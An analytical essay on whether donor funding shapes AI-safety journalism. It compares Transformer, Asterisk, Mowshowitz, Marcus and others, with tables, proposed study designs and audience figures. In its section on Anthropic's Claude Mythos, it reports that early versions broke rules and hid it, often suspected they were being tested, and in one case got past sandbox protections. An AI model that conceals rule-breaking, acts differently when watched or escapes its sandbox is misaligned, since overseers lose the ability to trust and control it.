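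### Hobbhahn's testimony

If grants buy time and training, the people Tarbell's reporters interview should notice, and Marius Hobbhahn did. He runs Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests AI models for deception, and several of these reporters had contacted him for articles. In his September 2025 review of the Tarbell Center, he praised their preparation, accuracy and critical questions. He wrote that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but often wrote better articles, and that by "better" he didn't mean "they represent my opinion".

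Hobbhahn's review is the most specific evidence available that Tarbell's programme improves reporting, and he is well placed to judge whether an article describes his own research correctly. But he had an interest, because the reporters had publicised his work and he was helping to fund their programme. Manifund gives him a budget to distribute, and he wrote the review to explain why he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell. His grant also influenced another donor, Marcus Abramovitch, who called it "a great sign" when explaining his own.

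Hobbhahn gave no number of articles or errors, and Tarbell's training may not be the only cause of what he saw. Someone who applies for a fellowship in AI reporting probably already enjoys reading AI papers. In a fair test, researchers would mark the errors in articles about their own work, with the bylines hidden. Some articles would be by fellows and others by equally experienced reporters in the same newsrooms. Some of the researchers should work on subjects that Tarbell's donors don't fund.

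### A small count of sources

The table below counts the sources in a few recent newsletters. It covers the two lead stories in Transformer's issue of 4 December 2026, the first two reports in issue 74 of the AI Safety Newsletter, from 3 June, and the first paragraphs of Mowshowitz's weekly posts of 26 November and 3 December. A source is a person, organisation, outlet or joint statement that the writer quotes, names or links to for information. Each source is counted once, and links to the writers' own earlier posts don't count. Understanding AI publishes separate articles instead of a weekly digest, so it has no close equivalent.

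| Type of source | Transformer | AI Safety Newsletter | Don't Worry About the Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and technology companies | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety groups and researchers | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Academics | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Government and politicians | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Press and podcasts | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Critics of the focus on catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **11** | **8** |
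| Known to share a funder with the publication | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This table is only an illustration, because it has so few sources that one different news story could change any column completely. Transformer's column is full of politicians because its lead stories were about bills in Congress and hearings on Nvidia, the chipmaker. Ford's article on Mythos would have filled the top row instead. Mowshowitz's posts go on to cover dozens of topics, so his column misses most of his sources.

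The only funding link between Transformer's column and its sources is a loose one, through Bloomberg, which has hosted Tarbell fellows. The AI Safety Newsletter relies on its own publisher, the Center for AI Safety. The second report in the issue covers a paper in which the centre argues that the fear of AI systems betraying their users could discourage countries and companies from using AI recklessly. The writer supports the argument with an earlier paper from the centre and one from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a grant-funded think tank that may share donors with the centre. She quotes nobody who doubts the argument. The Future of Life Institute's monthly newsletter also gives prominent space to the institute's own projects, including a safety index, a litigation hub and an assembly it held in Washington. Readers can see who publishes these newsletters, so they should expect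 them to feature the publisher's work.

More than a quarter of the 29 sources were other press outlets and podcasts. This is normal for digests, but it means an error in one report can spread to several digests. A reader who sees the same claim in three newsletters may also think three people checked it.

The row of zeros for critics is partly due to which articles were sampled, because Transformer reports opposing views elsewhere. In *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, Hashim reported that the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bill and the campaign group Public Citizen disliked it. He also disclosed that the Future of Life Institute funded his publisher. In *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the writers weighed the claims of safety groups against those of industry-backed groups and agreed with industry that few voters ranked AI as their top issue.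 In *A deal not worth making*, Hashim partly accepted the commentators Dean Ball and Anton Leicht's case for a deal on federal AI legislation, then urged supporters of AI safety to "show some backbone". Still, most of these opponents disagree with safety groups about laws and tactics, rather than about whether catastrophic risk gets too much attention.

### Asterisk's essays

Asterisk doesn't publish news, so it would fit poorly in the table. According to its contributor guide, it wants analytical essays in which writers show their work, and its editors like blog posts that start from a very specific question and explain how the author answered it. They also accept interviews, book reviews and round-table discussions. Magazine pieces average 3,000 to 5,000 words and must fit the issue's theme, which is "Secrets" for Winter 2027. Shorter, more topical pieces go on a blog called Dagger.

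The editors invite academics and other experts, as well as journalists, to write. People proposing an article must say which sources they would use, whether they would do any reporting, and what qualifies them to write it.

When an expert writes the essay, the author is also the main source. A researcher can explain a method without a reporter misunderstanding it, and a long essay has room for steps of an argument that a news story would cut. But a reporter would normally ask someone else whether the expert was right. In an essay, the editor has to do that, or the author has to raise objections to their own work. Asterisk's editors ask for "counterintuitive ideas", which probably brings in some writers who disagree with the magazine's donors. It may also favour surprising claims over correct but dull ones.

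Round-tables can solve part of this problem if the editors invite people who disagree. For a grant-funded magazine, the choice of guests matters more than any rule about quotations, and readers can judge that choice from the list of names.

### Is it a closed circle?

Critics of donor-funded AI journalism could make a good case from Hashim's interview alone. He was working for Tarbell when he gave it, at a workshop run by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The podcast had received money from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker. Everyone involved was open about these ties, but the interviewer and Hashim belonged to the same small community, and they were discussing why outsiders misunderstood it.

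The community also includes writers who don't take grants. Mowshowitz, whose readers pay him, gave thanks in *AI #196* (2026) that people now trust him to give away "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he supports. Some of the people he writes about may therefore need his approval, and a researcher who hopes for some of that money has more reason to answer his questions than to tell him he is wrong.

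Hashim, Transformer's editor, will soon have a similar problem, because he is now raising money from donors who also pay many of the experts he might quote. In *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) announced in October that Transformer was leaving Tarbell to become an independent organisation, and asked readers at foundations to contact Hashim about supporting it.

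The usual reply is that few people have expertise in this field, so any competent reporter would call the same ones. Last Week in AI, an advertiser-supported newsletter, provides some evidence for this. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared, reports suggested that the model did some of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. The newsletter included OpenAI's denial and quoted three worried outsiders, Mowshowitz and Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, so the newsletter went to a group that Coefficient funds even though it had no donor of its own to please.

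AI companies also draw the writers' attention to the same subjects. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Mowshowitz's *AI #172* and the newsletters of the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute all covered either Anthropic's warnings about AI that builds better AI or the idea of slowing down that followed from them. They did so because Anthropic had published something important. Their funding can hardly explain the overlap, since it comes variously from grants, readers' payments and the budgets of advocacy groups.

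Simple arithmetic also supports the reply. Suppose ten organisations can judge a technical question about AI safety, and one donor funds eight of them. A reporter who picks three at random will pick three of the donor's grantees 47% of the time, and at least two 93% of the time. Such an overlap in an article is therefore very weak evidence that the reporter was biased. A critic would need to show that the reporter chose the donor's grantees more often than chance would.

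The reply works best for narrow technical questions, such as whether people can still follow a model's reasoning. It is much weaker for questions about jobs, law, elections or which harms deserve attention first, because thousands of people outside AI safety know about those. The AI Now Institute's news report *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes one of them, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, whom a specialist newsletter could easily find. She argues that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

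People in the AI safety community also disagree with one another. According to Hashim and his colleagues, a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic alarmed many safety advocates in October, and the Center for AI Safety reported a clash over strategy among advocates the following month. Writers can find plenty of conflict within the community, which may make it easier to forget that most of the people involved think AI could be catastrophic.

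The reply also leaves out the donors' role in creating this concentration of expertise. Coefficient and others paid for much of the research that made these people experts. Hashim said that Tarbell took inspiration from groups that introduce reporters to climate scientists. Those scientists mostly work for universities and public agencies in many countries, so a reporter who doubts one of them can easily find another funded by someone else. In AI safety, the same donors often fund both the introductions and the experts. Tarbell could reduce the problem with little effort by introducing its fellows to more academics, economists and critics like Khlaaf.

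## Tone on catastrophic risk

Writers who use the same documents and experts can still disagree about how worried their readers should be. Transformer says openly that it starts from the view that there is a "non-negligible chance" that transformative AI is close. It gives no probability or date, but considers the odds over the coming decades high enough to take seriously.

The statement commits them to very little as a forecast, since someone could sign it whether they put the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at 5% or 95%. It probably has more effect on which stories they choose. Editors with this view are likely to run an article about a model that misbehaves in a safety test before one about a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. A reader who mostly sees the first kind may end up more worried, even if the writing is calm.

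Asterisk's editors have changed how they describe the magazine. When its editor first asked for articles in 2022, she called it a magazine of "ideas from in and around Effective Altruism" and expected most pieces to cover the movement's usual causes. She wrote that the magazine was against lazy metaphors and "the end of life as we know it". When the first issue came out that November, the editors advertised a journal of clear writing and clear thinking, in a description that no longer mentioned the movement. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors, had collapsed that month. That gave the editors a reason to drop the movement's name, though a magazine for general readers might have dropped it anyway.

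As of 2026, Asterisk's editors call it "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area". They expect the future to be "very big and very strange", a view contributors can share without thinking the future will be bad. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2024, so the magazine could evidently move away from the movement's label without losing its main funder.

### Disagreement in donor-funded publications

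Asterisk's first issue included articles on US nuclear policy and monkeypox. It also included a critical review of *What We Owe the Future*, a book about our duties to future generations by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. The reviewer, Kelsey Piper, is a journalist sympathetic to the movement. The review was a good early sign of editorial independence, but it is weak evidence about the magazine's tone on AI, because a reviewer can criticise the book and still fear AI.

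Asterisk's exchanges on AI are better evidence. In 2025, it published a conversation about the speed of AI progress between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who worked for Open Philanthropy. Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article for it with the team behind AI 2027, setting out where the two groups agreed. AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and people may lose control of it within a few years. Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay for a magazine in which the best-known sceptics could answer its staff at length.

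On Asterisk's Substack in 2026, Nat Purser criticised a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and share its gains. Its sponsors presented it as a pause to protect humanity, which might appeal to donors who fear AI. Hashim quoted Purser with approval in Transformer and called the bill poorly thought out.

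His objections were those of someone who takes the danger seriously. He complained that the bill didn't define "safe" or plan for an international treaty, and that development might move to countries with fewer safeguards. He also worried that environmental and labour groups would push catastrophic risk aside within the campaign against AI. Ocasio-Cortez had called problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs "existential", a word he thought truly meant "we might all die". An editor who thought the risk was negligible would have attacked the bill for different reasons, such as the cost of not building data centres.

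When Transformer expanded in September 2025, it opened an outside opinion section with an article by Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar. It had also just published Nikita Ostrovsky's report on why a team at the UK's AI Security Institute had criticised tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. That report came closer to criticising the funders' own field, because such tests are a standard part of AI safety research.

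Other nonprofit outlets take a more alarmed tone than Transformer. One example is the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. In the episode *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin (2026) told listeners that Anthropic had built an AI able to break into "almost any computer on Earth". The episode's summary mentioned Anthropic staff who were scared of their own model for the first time.

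Donor-funded publications therefore carry a fairly wide range of views, but in these examples only guests doubt that catastrophe deserves so much attention. The staff writers and editors disagree about bills, tests and tactics.

### Alarm and scepticism without safety donors

Writers who don't depend on AI safety grants disagree most widely about catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, who lives partly on voluntary payments, is at the alarmed end. In April 2026, he wrote in *Claude Mythos #2* that "we are headed into existential danger", because he saw models like Mythos as a large step towards AI that does its own research. But in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he also called Fable 5 the best model available to the public and was delighted by its comments on his drafts.

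Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold posts at Princeton, describe their subject in their tagline as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence." According to the Berkman Klein Center, they contrast their view with utopian and dystopian ones.

Their argument depends on how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, and both from the slower process of people adopting the products and adapting to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, so a high test score doesn't show that a product is useful. On catastrophic risk, he says there is work to do but society is on track. He wants policymakers to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

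TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* applies this argument to Mythos, quoting their line that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Mowshowitz disagrees most sharply with that claim. He thinks the biggest dangers will come from models that companies use internally. In *Claude Mythos*, his post on the model's system card, he pointed out that Anthropic had spent 24 hours checking an early version before its staff could use it widely. He thought this might have been the most important decision of all, because a badly misaligned model could do fatal damage from inside the company.

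The slogan about deployment doesn't fully address his point, since a company that runs a model on its own systems has arguably deployed it. The main disagreement is over how much harm a model could do there before somebody stopped it. A subscriber to both newsletters would need that answer more than an impression of who sounds calmer.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their emphasis. On its archive page, AI as Normal Technology describes its earlier form, AI Snake Oil, as a project to expose dubious and harmful products already in use. A June 2024 article there was subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." That prediction could still prove true, but it would not have prepared a reader for the models of 2026. AI as Normal Technology now deals mainly with the medium-term future, and its writers have compared their forecast directly with AI 2027.

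Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue that society can manage AI, whereas Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who accepts paid subscriptions on Substack, argues that AI companies exaggerate what it can do. According to Futurism, he thinks some of the fear about AI is industry propaganda, and that executives may talk about human-level systems to raise the value of their companies. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make the companies' claims about capability harder to dismiss, but his suspicion of their motives doesn't depend on AI being weak. He also wants stronger regulation.

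Marcus is a retired professor, so he probably needs his subscribers less than Lee or Newton does. Even so, all these writers could change their minds about catastrophe without upsetting a safety donor. Their strong disagreement suggests that writers' existing beliefs greatly affect their tone.

### One announcement in four newsletters

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners in Project Glasswing, which would use the model to find flaws so that developers could fix them before attackers had similar tools.

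Ford covered the model for Transformer the next day. Newton wrote *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* for Platformer, and Mowshowitz wrote several long posts. Marcus gave the sceptical case in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. The table compares one article by each writer.

| | Transformer | Platformer | Mowshowitz | Marcus |
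|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | Donors | Readers, some advertising | Readers' voluntary payments, consulting | Readers' subscriptions, though probably not his main support |
| **Headline** | "Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules — and tries to hide it" | "Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled" | "Claude Mythos #2: Cybersecurity and Project Glasswing" | "Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown" |
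| **Main claim about danger** | Companies are struggling to tell whether powerful models are safe | Criminals and hostile states may soon have similar abilities | Catastrophic hacking threats now, existential danger ahead | A proof of concept, not an immediate threat |
| **Evidence** | Anthropic's system card and risk update | Anthropic's announcement, one outside expert, statements from partners | Anthropic's technical reports, partners' cooperation, researchers' and critics' posts | The conditions of one test, results from smaller models, comparison with earlier models |
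| **Doubts** | The incidents were rare and minor, apparently only in early versions | AI companies' warnings can be marketing, and the project may not be enough | He isn't a security expert, and older models can find some of the flaws | Anthropic made the danger sound more immediate than it was |
| **Policy conclusion** | None for governments; companies need better tests | Government should take more interest, and regulation is too weak | Limited release, export controls, transparency rules, more data centres | Put regulation and technical defences in order |

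Of the four, only Ford concentrated on whether the model itself behaved well. In tests, Anthropic had found rare cases where early versions broke rules and hid it. Ford told readers that the stakes in these cases were low and that Anthropic didn't think the model had hidden goals. But she also called this the kind of failure researchers had feared for decades, and imagined a stronger model that tried to solve climate change by getting rid of people. Her headline is more frightening than most of the article because it leaves out that the incidents were rare and that the final version seemed to behave better.

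Ford's doubts about the tests were better supported. In about 29% of transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model suspected a test, even though the model had not written this down. Anthropic also admitted that its methods would not be rigorous enough for more capable models. Ford criticised the company's argument that Mythos would probably behave because earlier models had, an argument Anthropic now trusted less.

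Mowshowitz, who covered the same material in his post on the system card, was more trusting than Ford about the current model. "Yes, I am taking Anthropic's word for all of this," he wrote. He explained that the company had demonstrated real flaws, its partners had cooperated and a lie would quickly have backfired. He was confident that Anthropic had judged the model's behaviour correctly, though less confident than the company was.

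He was much more pessimistic than Ford about later models. He thought a sufficiently advanced system could pass all of these tests and still be dangerous. He quoted both Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who would not call Mythos "even slightly 'aligned'", and an Anthropic employee who partly disagreed. In this case, the reader-funded writer gave more space to extreme warnings than the donor-funded one.

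Newton made his usual disclosure about his fiancé and acknowledged that AI companies' warnings could look like a strange form of marketing, so he asked outside experts. He quoted only one from an interview, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who called the project "really necessary" and expected freely downloadable models to catch up in finding bugs within about six months. Newton's other security expert worked for Cisco, a partner in the project, so the plural "experts" in his headline depends partly on people who had joined Anthropic's effort.

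Some of Marcus's reasons are stronger than others. He was right that sandboxing, a protection that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, was turned off in one of the tests. But Anthropic also reported a case in which the model got past such protections in a web browser. Marcus thought open models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. This matches a test by the security company Aisle, in which small models recognised some of the same flaws after researchers showed them the relevant code. When someone pointed out on social media that Mythos had to find the flaws itself, Marcus thanked them for the clarification.

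Marcus also called Mythos only incrementally better than recent models. The Anthropic figures Mowshowitz cited don't support this for hacking. In one test, Mythos turned flaws into working attacks 72.4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the company's previous best model. Marcus's view that ordinary people faced no immediate threat is easier to defend, because Anthropic had kept the model from the public.

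Mowshowitz also included less alarming estimates. Redwood researcher Greenblatt withdrew an earlier statement about the danger and guessed that a public release with hasty safeguards would cause tens of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that giving the whole model away might cost hundreds of billions, but not within days. Coefficient funds Redwood, so this is a small example of someone at a donor-funded organisation correcting an alarming claim downwards.

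The policy conclusions don't correspond neatly to the level of alarm. Mowshowitz, the most worried of the four, wanted the United States to build data centres so that defenders would have more computing power than attackers. Marcus, the least worried, wanted stronger regulation. Ford didn't ask governments for anything.

Observers also disagreed about the coverage as a whole. In a social media post that Mowshowitz reproduced, Hashim complained that no major news site had put the story near the top of its front page, and that the media were failing to cover "the insane moment we are in". The security expert Bruce Schneier thought reporters had been too obliging. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the launch a successful public relations exercise and said many reporters had repeated its talking points. He also wrote that the need to prepare for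 such attacks was more urgent than ever. He saw no contradiction between a danger being real and a company profiting from it, and journalists could usefully take the same view.

Later events don't clearly favour one side. In September, Schneier reported in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* that software companies were issuing unprecedented numbers of fixes, and he thought AI was helping defenders more than attackers. The fixes support the claim that AI could find serious flaws. The lack of a disaster could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the limited release worked.

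In this example, the tone of the donor-funded article was neither the most alarmed nor the least. But this is only one event, and the four writers were not fully independent. Ford quoted Newton's column, and all four relied on information that Anthropic chose to publish. Anthropic also revised its *System Card* (2026) the day after releasing it, correcting findings from an outside evaluator and removing a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model.

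### How a study could detect funder influence

No well-known study has tested whether donors change the tone of AI coverage. Even a large comparison of today's donor-funded and reader-funded articles couldn't settle the question, because donors may choose writers who were already worried about catastrophic risk.

Comparing the same writers before and after a grant would help. Suppose researchers score articles for alarm from 0 to 10 and get the following invented results.

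| | Before the grants | After the grants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers who received grants | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Writers who did not | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

Writers with grants ended up 2.5 points more alarmed than those without, but 2.0 points of that gap existed before they received any money. Both groups became more worried over time, perhaps because of the news. The estimated effect of the grants, using difference-in-differences, is the remaining 0.5 points, or a fifth of the final gap.

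The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants. That may be false here, because people who apply for AI reporting grants probably follow the subject closely and might have reacted more strongly to a bad year of news anyway.

The method also requires articles from before the grant, which Asterisk and Transformer can't supply because donors have supported them from the start or soon after. Fellows who had earlier reporting jobs would be better subjects, although many would have covered something other than AI.

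Newton may become a useful case because he wrote his Mythos column six months before Tarbell announced its grant to his podcast, and Platformer has years of earlier columns. A researcher could compare his writing on AI risk before and after October 2026 with that of similar columnists. But he already had ties to Tarbell through its judging panel, and a comparison based on one writer can't establish much about grants in general.

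Comparing grantees with rejected applicants would deal with selection more directly. If Tarbell scores its applicants and accepts the top 20, the people ranked 18th and 23rd are probably similar in ability and outlook, so a difference between them after the decision is more likely to come from the fellowship. Better still, Tarbell could choose by lottery among applicants it can't separate. Researchers would have to follow the rejected applicants too. Some of them might leave journalism, which would bias the comparison if the least worried were the most likely to leave.

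The small size of the field is a serious obstacle. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

**n ≈ 16 ÷ d²**

where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much writers normally differ. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. For a moderate effect of d = 0.5, the study would need 64 fellows and 64 rejected applicants. At the 20 fellows a year that Tarbell was planning for 2026, that would take more than three years, even if every fellow were suitable. An effect half as large would need 256 people in each group, and nearly 13 years. Scoring more articles by each writer would help somewhat, but 50 articles by one person are not worth 50 separate people.

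Even a well-designed comparison might not show why the tone changed. A reporter could become more worried because Tarbell's training taught them something true about AI, which Tarbell would call education even if critics might call it influence. Pressure to please a donor should be strongest as a renewal approaches and weaker just after the money arrives, whereas a reporter's knowledge wouldn't vary with the grant calendar. Researchers could therefore compare articles written in the six months before each renewal with those from the six months after it, again allowing for changes in the news.

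All these designs need a fair way to score tone. Coders who know that an article came from Transformer or Marcus may find the alarm or scepticism they expect, so researchers should remove the outlet's name, the byline and other clues. In the Mythos articles, they would have to cut Newton's disclosure about his fiancé and Mowshowitz's references to his earlier posts. At least two coders should score each article separately, and the coders should include some who fear catastrophe and some who don't.

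They should also score different judgements separately, such as present danger, danger from later models, trust in the company and support for regulation. Marcus would score low on present danger and high on support for regulation. Mowshowitz would score high on both trust in Anthropic and danger from later models, and averaging the two might make him look moderate.

Blind scoring alone can't separate influence from selection, but it needs no help from donors and is much cheaper than the other designs. Researchers could start by picking a dozen events that all the newsletters covered in their free archives. A comparison with rejected applicants would need Tarbell or Coefficient to share its records, under an agreement to keep the applicants' names confidential.

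## Which policymakers read these publications

Transformer's backers want decision-makers to read it, which is a different aim from reaching a large audience. In a legislator's office, one adviser often follows technology along with several other subjects and briefs everyone else. If that adviser subscribes to a newsletter, the whole office may hear about an article, but the publisher counts only one subscriber.

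Free access makes it easier to reach such a person, but a publisher also depends heavily on colleagues forwarding the email. Transformer's weekly issue opens with a link for people who were forwarded it. *The unseen acceleration* (2025), Transformer's last weekly issue of that year, called sharing by readers the "single best source" of growth and asked for more of it. By default, Transformer sends subscribers only two or three emails a week, which probably makes a busy official less likely to unsubscribe.

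Publishers can also advertise for readers. By April 2026, Transformer was running paid campaigns on LinkedIn, where advertisers can target people by employer and job title. LinkedIn was a sensible choice, judging by surveys of the reading habits of Washington policy insiders by Avoq, a lobbying and communications firm in the city. Avoq's *LinkedIn emerges as the only shared platform* (2025) reported that Democrats, Republicans and supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement all relied on the site, and the firm found much the same a year later. An earlier Avoq survey, described in PR Daily's *By the Numbers*, found that nearly 75% of insiders used LinkedIn at least once a day.

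An official may also come across a newsletter's work in a bigger publication. In April 2025, Transformer (2025) listed eight outlets that had cited it, including the New York Times, Politico and Axios. It listed the same eight in a job advertisement late that year, but neither list shows how often they cite it. Sometimes the editor writes for the bigger publication himself. In September 2026, Hashim criticized President Trump's position on AI in The Guardian, then continued the argument in his own newsletter (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). The Guardian has far more readers than Transformer, although an article like that may not persuade many people in Republican offices.

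Events reach the fewest people, but the organiser knows who came. Understanding AI has held a drinks evening in Washington, and Transformer has considered holding events too.

### Transformer's targets

When Transformer advertised for a managing editor in April 2025, it wanted 40,000 subscribers within a year. That September it had just over 6,000. In April 2026, Transformer's *We're hiring a Head of Audience* reported over 11,000, "with a particular expansion in DC". Transformer hoped for more than 20,000 by the end of the year.

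The new target was half the old one and much more realistic. The list had grown by about 700 people a month since September. At that pace, it would reach roughly 17,000 by the end of December. If it kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would pass 23,000. Transformer doesn't seem to have published a newer total, so outsiders can't tell whether the list is on course.

AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, credited Transformer with over 13,000 subscribers on 2 December 2025, which is more than Transformer's own later count. The list may have shrunk after that date, perhaps because Transformer removed dead addresses. AIWI may also have included people who follow the newsletter on Substack without receiving it by email. It was publicising an article that prominently featured its own work, so it had no reason to look for a smaller figure. Transformer's count is probably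 more accurate, because its staff can see the list.

Transformer has spent money on Washington in particular. It offered $90,000 to $120,000 for a reporter to cover the White House, Congress and the main states (*We're hiring a policy reporter*). It hired Veronica Irwin, who had covered cryptocurrency policy (Roush 2026, *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter*). A policy reporter can also bring in readers, since a committee aide who has talked to her will probably want to read what she wrote. But Transformer reported its growth in Washington only about two months after announcing the hire, so much of that growth may have come from the advertising or from rising interest in AI.

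Oliver Kemp, Transformer's head of audience, is now responsible for finding more of these readers. Transformer advertised the post at $92,000 to $128,000 in the United States, with lower pay in Britain. If someone on the American salary added 9,000 subscribers in a year, each would cost $10 to $14, before any spending on advertisements. A subscription newsletter that keeps about $4.35 a year for each person on its mailing list would need more than two years to earn that back. A donor who wants officials to understand AI might consider $14 a very good price for reaching one, even though many of the other subscribers are students.

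### What the audience figures count

The table sets Transformer's total beside the figures for six other newsletters.

| Publication | Main funding | Audience | Date | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Donors | Over 11,000 subscribers | April 2026 | Transformer |
| AI Safety Newsletter | Employer | Over 23,000 subscribers | 2026 or earlier | Center for AI Safety |
| EU AI Act Newsletter | Employer | Over 50,000 subscribers | Undated | Future of Life Institute, on its staff page |
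| Import AI | Employer | 70,000 readers a week | Undated | Clark |
| Blood in the Machine | Readers | Over 45,000 subscribers | Undated | Counter on its home page |
| Platformer | Readers, some advertising | More than 200,000 readers a week | 2026 or earlier | Newton |
| Understanding AI | Mixed | More than 290,000 readers | August 2026 | Lee |

Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* covers technology and labour "for everyone Silicon Valley is happening to", so officials are not its main audience. Uuk's list has been growing, since other undated pages give its size as over 40,000 and over 45,000. Clark's figure could be several years old.

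The totals also overlap, so adding the two lists together would count some officials twice. Substack newsletters can recommend one another. The Center for AI Safety recommends the *EU AI Act Newsletter* to its readers, and Uuk uses that newsletter to recommend the *AI Safety Newsletter* and *AI Frontiers*, both of which the centre publishes. These recommendations help each publication find readers interested in AI policy.

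A subscriber total counts email addresses, including those of people who changed jobs or lost interest. *Email Newsletters as a Source of News* (Lipka, Matsa and Tomasik, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 American adults from August 2025. Among those who got any news from newsletters, 62% said they didn't read most of the ones they received. Officials who follow AI for their jobs may well read more of theirs. But the survey also found that 71% of newsletter readers subscribed to fewer than five, so a new title may have to replace an old one.

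Open rates are meant to measure reading more directly. The publisher puts a tiny image in each email and counts an "open" when the reader's mail program loads it. Some programs load every image automatically, so emails that people ignored can be counted as opened. If a government office's security filter blocks images, emails read there aren't counted, and the publisher might conclude that nobody there was interested. Open rates also leave out colleagues who received a forwarded copy.

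For a publication that wants to influence policy, who subscribes matters more than how many do. Transformer has said in job advertisements that its subscribers include senior officials in the US and UK governments and leaders at every major AI company. This is quite likely true, since Transformer had readers in government even before its public launch. But it doesn't name the officials or say how many subscribe, and the claim would be true even if only a handful did.

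The number that would settle most of these comparisons follows from a simple formula:

**officials who read an issue = subscribers × share who are officials × share of those officials who read it**

None of these publishers seems to have released the share of its subscribers who work in government. A newsletter could reach about as many officials as one with a list 26 times as long, as an example with invented percentages shows. If 5% of Transformer's 11,000 subscribers are officials and half of them read a given issue, it reaches 275 officials. If 0.2% of Understanding AI's 290,000 readers are officials and half of them read a given article, it reaches 290.

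The Future of Life Institute makes the boldest claim about this audience, calling the EU AI Act Newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers" on the law on *The AI Act* website (Uuk, 2021). Most of the newsletter's 50,000 subscribers must have other jobs, since so few officials work on AI. The website also has a compliance checker and a guide for small businesses, so many subscribers are probably company staff trying to find out what the law requires. The newsletter could still be the one EU officials read most, because it has fewer rivals on such a narrow subject, but the institute gives no evidence for this on the page.

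### What surveys of policymakers show

Several recent surveys have covered reading habits in Washington. In the largest, the consultancy Penta Group questioned 2,060 people between 3 February and 20 April 2026. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* describes them as federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) adds "key opinion formers", so some of the sample may not work in government.

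Penta asked which areas were "in the greatest need of additional federal regulation", and 51% of respondents put AI in their top three, well ahead of any other subject. AI tools informed the views of 27% on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI tools at least once a day, most often for background research.

Chatbots could change how newsletters reach officials. An aide who would once have looked for an explanation of a bill may now ask a chatbot, which can search the web and draw on free articles but usually can't use text behind a paywall. Transformer's articles could then reach an office where nobody subscribes. But the aide may not notice or open the source, and the publisher may never learn that its article was used.

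Avoq (2026) used a panel of Washington insiders run by the polling firm Quadrant Strategies, but its press release doesn't give the sample size. It found that Republicans read newsletters significantly more than other news sources, while Democrats preferred news sites and MAGA insiders favoured X and web searches. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to follow opinion writers through newsletters and articles. The most followed opinion leaders were Ezra Klein among Democrats, Jake Sherman of Punchbowl News among Republicans, and Elon Musk among MAGA insiders.

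Neither Penta nor Avoq names Transformer, Asterisk, Import AI or any other publication in this field in these published results. The public affairs firm DCI and the polling company Victory Phones did not name any either when they released a survey of 400 insiders in spring 2026. According to Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026), more than half of the insiders spent over three hours a day on news and policy material, and 36% said podcasts were their main source of information on the way to work. The Center for AI Safety is well placed to reach that group because it also releases its newsletter as a podcast. The audio version of *AISN #76* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lasts about 13 minutes.

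Avoq's 2024 survey of 200 insiders, half of them Republicans and half Democrats, asked about newsletters by name. About 65% read political newsletters every day, down from roughly 75% a year earlier. Politico Playbook was the most popular in both parties, and Politico Influence and Punchbowl News AM also did well. These newsletters cover Washington in general, so they aren't direct substitutes for one about AI, but a specialist title has to compete with them for readers' time in the morning.

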